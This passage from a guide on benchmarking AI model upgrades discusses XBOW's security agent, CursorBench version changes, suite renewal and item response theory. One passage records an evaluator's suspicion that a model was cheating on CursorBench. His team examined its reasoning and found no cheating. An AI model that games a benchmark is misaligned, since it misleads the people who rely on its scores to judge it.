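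The change could have been sudden even if the models improved steadily. Willison (2026) writes that small improvements in GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder programming problems became solvable. Jobs with many steps can produce this pattern. An agent finishes 1% of its 20-step jobs if each step succeeds 80% of the time, 12% at 90% and 54% at 97%. A company in ZeroPath's position would gain little from the first improvement and a lot from the second.

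### XBOW's jump with GPT-5

XBOW sells an AI agent for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a customer's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model was on par with its predecessor o3 in OpenAI's own security tests, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. But de Moor and Ziegler (2025) report in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 raised their agent's pass rate on internal tests from 55% to 79%. In a run on real systems, the agent with GPT-5 broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

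The two results don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with its previous best setup, a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. But XBOW had gained little from o3, so its agent would probably have improved at least as much if it had moved from o3 to GPT-5.

De Moor and Ziegler attribute much of the gain to XBOW's platform, which supplies tools designed for language models and a coordinator that divides the work among specialised agents. They quote OpenAI's warning, in its report on GPT-5, that a better harness might produce higher scores than OpenAI's own tests did. However, the earlier models were also using the platform when they scored 55%, so it can't explain the whole gain, and GPT-5 was evidently better at using it.

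Grading errors may account for a little of the gain. In one category of vulnerability, XBOW's automatic checker accepted some false findings from GPT-5, and the company had to improve the checker. In another category, the share of false findings fell from 18% to zero, although the agent reported almost twice as many vulnerabilities.

XBOW's experience also helps explain ZeroPath's. De Moor and Ziegler found that early reasoning models made their agent worse. Those models were good at problems that can be solved by thinking, such as proofs, but looking for a vulnerability mostly means exploring. One agent reasoned for many minutes before sending a request to the website, and its eventual attempt failed completely. Later models explored more, and GPT-5 combined exploring with planning.

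Two companies with different harnesses found the same generation of models disappointing, so the cause was probably not specific to ZeroPath's product. This supports the view that the gains were narrow. The harnesses could still be the cause, because both companies may have designed them around how older models behaved.

By April 2026, XBOW was reporting results from tests on open-source applications, which it freezes at a version with a known vulnerability. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) gives the share of vulnerabilities that the agent missed with each model.

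| Model in XBOW's agent | Vulnerabilities missed | Change in misses from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | |
| Opus 4.6 | 18% | 55% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 44% fewer |

GPT-5 found 60% of the vulnerabilities, compared with its 79% pass rate the previous August. The model is unlikely to have become worse, so the two figures presumably come from different tests and can't be treated as a trend.

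Ziegler doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities in the suite. With 100, the gap between 18% and 10% could well be chance, but with 500 it almost certainly wouldn't be. The vulnerabilities were also known before the tests, so a newer model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. XBOW could check for this by comparing each model's results on vulnerabilities that became public before its training ended with its results on those that became public after.

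XBOW runs these tests with and without giving the agent the application's source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that, in Ziegler's words, it "effectively killed our benchmark". Like many public benchmarks, the private suite had become saturated, at least for tests that include the code.

### Qodo's missing improvement

Anthropic says Qodo was unimpressed with Opus 4.5 at first because Qodo's coding tests, which asked for an answer in a single step, didn't capture the model's gains on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests in which the model works as an agent, and these showed the gains much more clearly.

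This is Anthropic's account of a customer's experience with an Anthropic model, and it includes no scores. The explanation is plausible, but a company that keeps changing its tests until a new model looks better will eventually get that result even if the model hasn't improved. Qodo would need to show that the longer tasks resemble what its customers ask for and that older models do worse on them.

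CodeRabbit, which also sells AI code review, tested Opus 4.5 on 25 complex code changes with planted errors. A judge model graded each comment on whether it identified a planted error and whether it concerned something important. CodeRabbit concluded that the model's advantage was discipline, not greater raw intelligence. A suite that counted only the errors found might have missed this, and 25 code changes would have been too few for that count to show a modest gain.

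### Renewing a suite

Suppose the invented shop's capability set once again holds 50 hard tasks. The spring model passed 41 of them, and the autumn model passes 46. Only four remain, and one or two of those may be broken. The shop can renew the set in five steps:

1. Remove tasks that no longer match the product, and repair faulty ones.
2. Move mastered tasks to the regression set.
3. Add tasks that the product fails.
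4. Run the current model and at least one older model on both the old and the new version.
5. Give the new version its own number, and start a new line on the chart.

The shop needs a rule for when a task counts as mastered, such as the current model passing it in five trials out of five. But a task that the agent passes 80% of the time will meet this standard by luck about a third of the time, so some of the tasks that the shop moves will fail later even though nothing has changed. The baseline therefore has to come from fresh trials, as it does for a capability set chosen from failures.

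New tasks can come from recent failures and from requests that the shop previously kept away from the agent, such as a customer disputing charges on three orders at once, one of which she has already partly returned. But if the shop takes all its new tasks from the current model's failures, the set will be biased against that model. Suppose two equally good models each fail ten of 100 candidate tasks, with no failures in common. On a set made from the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second scores ten. Running the first model again won't help if it fails those tasks every time. The shop can avoid this bias by choosing tasks by subject before it runs any model, or by taking equal numbers of failures from several models.

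A team can also renew a suite by grading its existing tasks more strictly. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports on 200 real-world programming tasks that the security company Endor Labs uses to compare agents. With Cursor's harness, Fable 5 produced working code in 72.6% of tasks but secure code in only 29%. A team whose scores for working code were near the maximum could focus on secure code instead, if its customers care about security.

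Running two models on both versions gives the shop a table like this:

| Invented support agent: hard tasks passed, of 50 | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 41 | 14 |
| Autumn model | 46 | 24 |

The autumn model did better than the spring model on both versions of the suite. The new version shows the difference more clearly, with a gap of ten tasks instead of five. If the shop had run only the spring model on the old version and only the autumn model on the new one, its chart would have shown a drop from 41 to 24.

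The provider will eventually retire the older model, but the shop can keep a copy of a model with public weights and run it on every future version of the suite. Such a model is useful for this even if no customer ever uses it.

A private suite could copy Terminal-Bench's version numbering. The first number changes when old results are no longer valid and every model has to attempt the tasks again, for example after a new task, a reworded prompt or a different time limit. The second changes when only the graders are different, so testers can regrade stored transcripts. The third changes when old scores still count, for example after improvements to the documentation. Version 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight: two were saturated, two were refused by models, two had public solutions, and two had problems that the maintainers couldn't resolve.

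### CursorBench's broken trend line

Jain wrote in March 2026 that Cursor renews CursorBench every few months to keep up with how developers use its agents. By then, a typical task had roughly doubled in size since the first version. Version 3.0 covered editing and reorganising code and fixing bugs. Version 3.1 added planning, code review and questions about a codebase, and version 3.2 added tests of instruction following and advanced tool use.

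Even these additions can change how large the gain from an upgrade appears. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 72.9% at maximum effort, presumably on an earlier version, whereas Cursor gives it 70.5% on version 3.2. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Cursor's announcement of the next model, reports a score of 73.4% for that model on version 3.2. The correct comparison is between the two version 3.2 scores, which differ by almost three points. Using Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 instead reduces the gain to half a point. Either gain may be within chance variation.

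Fable 5's original score was so high that Nate Schmidt, who runs Cursor's evaluations, thought "either the model's very smart, or the model is cheating". His team read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that the model had solved them without cheating.

Version 4.0 introduced much longer jobs, and scores fell sharply. The table compares the July results for version 3.2, plus Fable 5.1's later score, with results Cursor published for version 4.0 in November.

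| Model and effort setting | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, maximum | 73.4% | 51.8% | 21.6 |
| Opus 5, maximum | 70.0% | 46.6% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 67.2% | 41.7% | 25.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | no score | 57.8% | |

Opus 5.5 scores 11 points higher than Opus 5 on the same version of Cursor's suite, although the scores recorded at each model's release fell from 70.0% for Opus 5 to 57.8% for Opus 5.5. Readers can compare the two models on the same version only because Cursor ran Opus 5 again.

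They also cannot correct the chart by adding a fixed number of points to every new score, because the scores did not all fall by the same amount. Across the 27 combinations of model and effort setting with scores on both versions, the fall ranged from 21.0 to 28.9 points. Some rankings also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort scored 63.5% on version 3.2, slightly ahead of Opus 5 at low effort with 62.8%, but was five points behind it on version 4.0.

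The longer tasks also cost more to run. The average cost per task for Opus 5 at maximum effort rose from $8.23 to $11.95. A company that renews its suite with longer tasks may have to run fewer trials, which would make its results more subject to chance.

Version 4.1, a smaller revision, followed within weeks. It changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. According to Cursor, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%, overtaking Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort, which fell from 55.5% to 54.4%. Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort lost almost five points. The extra time probably helped agents that had been running out of it, but some of these changes may be due to chance. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering rule, this revision would have been version 5.0, a warning to readers not to mix its scores with earlier ones.

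Scores for successive models can also stop being comparable when the suite stays the same but the prompts or harness change. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, reports that Cursor attributes part of Fable 5.2's score to better prompts and a better harness. Comparing that score with an older model's score in the earlier harness would attribute the gains from Cursor's changes to the new model.

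### Item response theory

Designers of school exams have long had to compare students who took different papers. Item response theory does this by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each student. The same method works for tasks and models. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to judge models, gives the probability of success as:

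P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose an upgrade raises the model's ability from 2 to 3.

| Difficulty of the task | Success at ability 2 | Success at ability 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 6 | 2% | 5% | 3 |

The same improvement in a model adds 7 points on easy tasks, 24 on tasks close to the model's level and 3 on tasks far beyond it. A suite therefore shows an upgrade most clearly when many of its tasks are close to the models' level. As models improve, the suite needs harder tasks to keep up with them.

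Rearranging the formula gives θ − *b* = ln(P / (1 − P)), which converts a pass rate into a distance between ability and difficulty. If all the vulnerabilities in XBOW's suite were equally hard to find, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 would be 1.1 units of ability and the step from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 would be 0.7. In percentage points the steps are 22 and 8, which overstates how much smaller the second step was.

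The shop can use the same conversion to link its two versions. The autumn model passed 46 of 50 tasks on the old version and 24 of 50 on the new one, which convert to 2.44 and −0.08, so the new version is about 2.5 units harder. The spring model's results give almost the same difference. A year later, another model passed 34 of the new tasks, which converts to 0.75. Adding 2.5 gives 3.25, so this model would probably have passed about 48 of the 50 old tasks. This estimate doesn't require rerunning the old version.

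This estimate is rough, though. If each task is run once, the standard error of the link based on the autumn model is √(1/46 + 1/4 + 1/24 + 1/26), or about 0.6 units. Most of the error comes from the 1/4 term, which is large because the model failed only four of the old tasks. The 95% interval for the link is about 1.2 units either way, so the new model's score on the old version could be anywhere from 45 to 49. If the shop had renewed the suite when its model was passing 30 of the 50 tasks, the interval would have been about 0.8 units either way. This is a good reason to renew a suite well before the model passes nearly every task.

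Another way to link the versions is to keep some tasks in both, as exam boards do, and treat the difficulty of those tasks as fixed. Models that never ran on the same version can then be compared on the same scale. This works only if the shared tasks stay equally difficult. If the shop's engineers have spent a year adjusting the prompt to those tasks, the tasks have become easier for every model, and the link will make the newer models look more capable than they are.

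The scale has no natural zero. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that only the difference between ability θ and difficulty *b* affects the result, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. It therefore ties difficulty to the time people need for a task. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index instead uses two models as fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The index also takes each model's best score on a benchmark across all settings, so it may overstate the ability of a model that a product runs at low effort.

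*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch AI's underlying method, which uses models tested on more than one benchmark to put benchmarks of different difficulty on a common scale. This lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart. The shop could place its own suite on a similar scale by running it on several models with public scores, but estimating a separate difficulty for each of its 50 tasks would require results from far more models than a small company normally tests.

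The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, and this assumption fails on CursorBench. If each version had a single difficulty, version 4.0 would be about 1.05 units harder than version 3.2 on average. Opus 5 fell by less than that at all five effort levels. At medium effort, it should have fallen from 64.3% on version 3.2 to about 39% on version 4.0, but it scored 43.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol should have fallen from 60.0% to about 34% at the same effort level, but it scored 31.1%. Opus 5 may be better at long jobs, or Cursor may have improved its harness for Anthropic's models between July and November. Either way, a single link between the versions would understate the ability of one model and overstate that of the other.

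### Getting more out of tasks that every model passes

A suite can show differences in speed and cost even when models succeed equally often. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes software for building websites, reports results for 21 tasks with three runs each. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 and took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, while Opus 5 cost $120 and took 9.7 minutes. XBOW likewise counted how many actions its agent needed to find a vulnerability. GPT-5.4 had been faster than earlier GPT models, and GPT-5.5 found vulnerabilities that the others did not. GPT-5.5 also logged into target systems in about half as many steps as the next best model, and it was half as likely as earlier GPT models to persist for too long with a hopeless approach.

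*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a model's correct solutions to easy tasks can be used to predict how it will do on hard ones. The researchers used benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and security, and counted a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. A judge model compared a new model's successful transcripts with those of older models whose ability was already known, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict the new model's ability. They then measured that ability on the harder tasks, using item response theory.

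For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error of the predictions was 0.26, so a typical prediction was wrong by about half a unit of ability. Predicting the older models' average ability for every new model gave a squared error about five times as large. That baseline is weak because new models are usually better than the old average, and extending the trend might also have done well. But the transcripts clearly contained some information that was lost in the scores. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the transcripts or having a judge score each one separately, didn't do significantly better than predicting the average.

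The shop could try this by showing a judge pairs of successful refund conversations, one from each model, and asking which agent seems more capable. It would first need to check the judge on older models whose results on hard tasks the shop already knows. It might also lack the most useful evidence, the models' full reasoning, because companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal it. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the errors became three to four times as large in programming, security and science.

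The method was also unreliable when new types of model appeared. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple average in four of the ten half-year periods tested. When calibrated on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. For such an upgrade, the shop would still have to write harder tasks and run both models on them.
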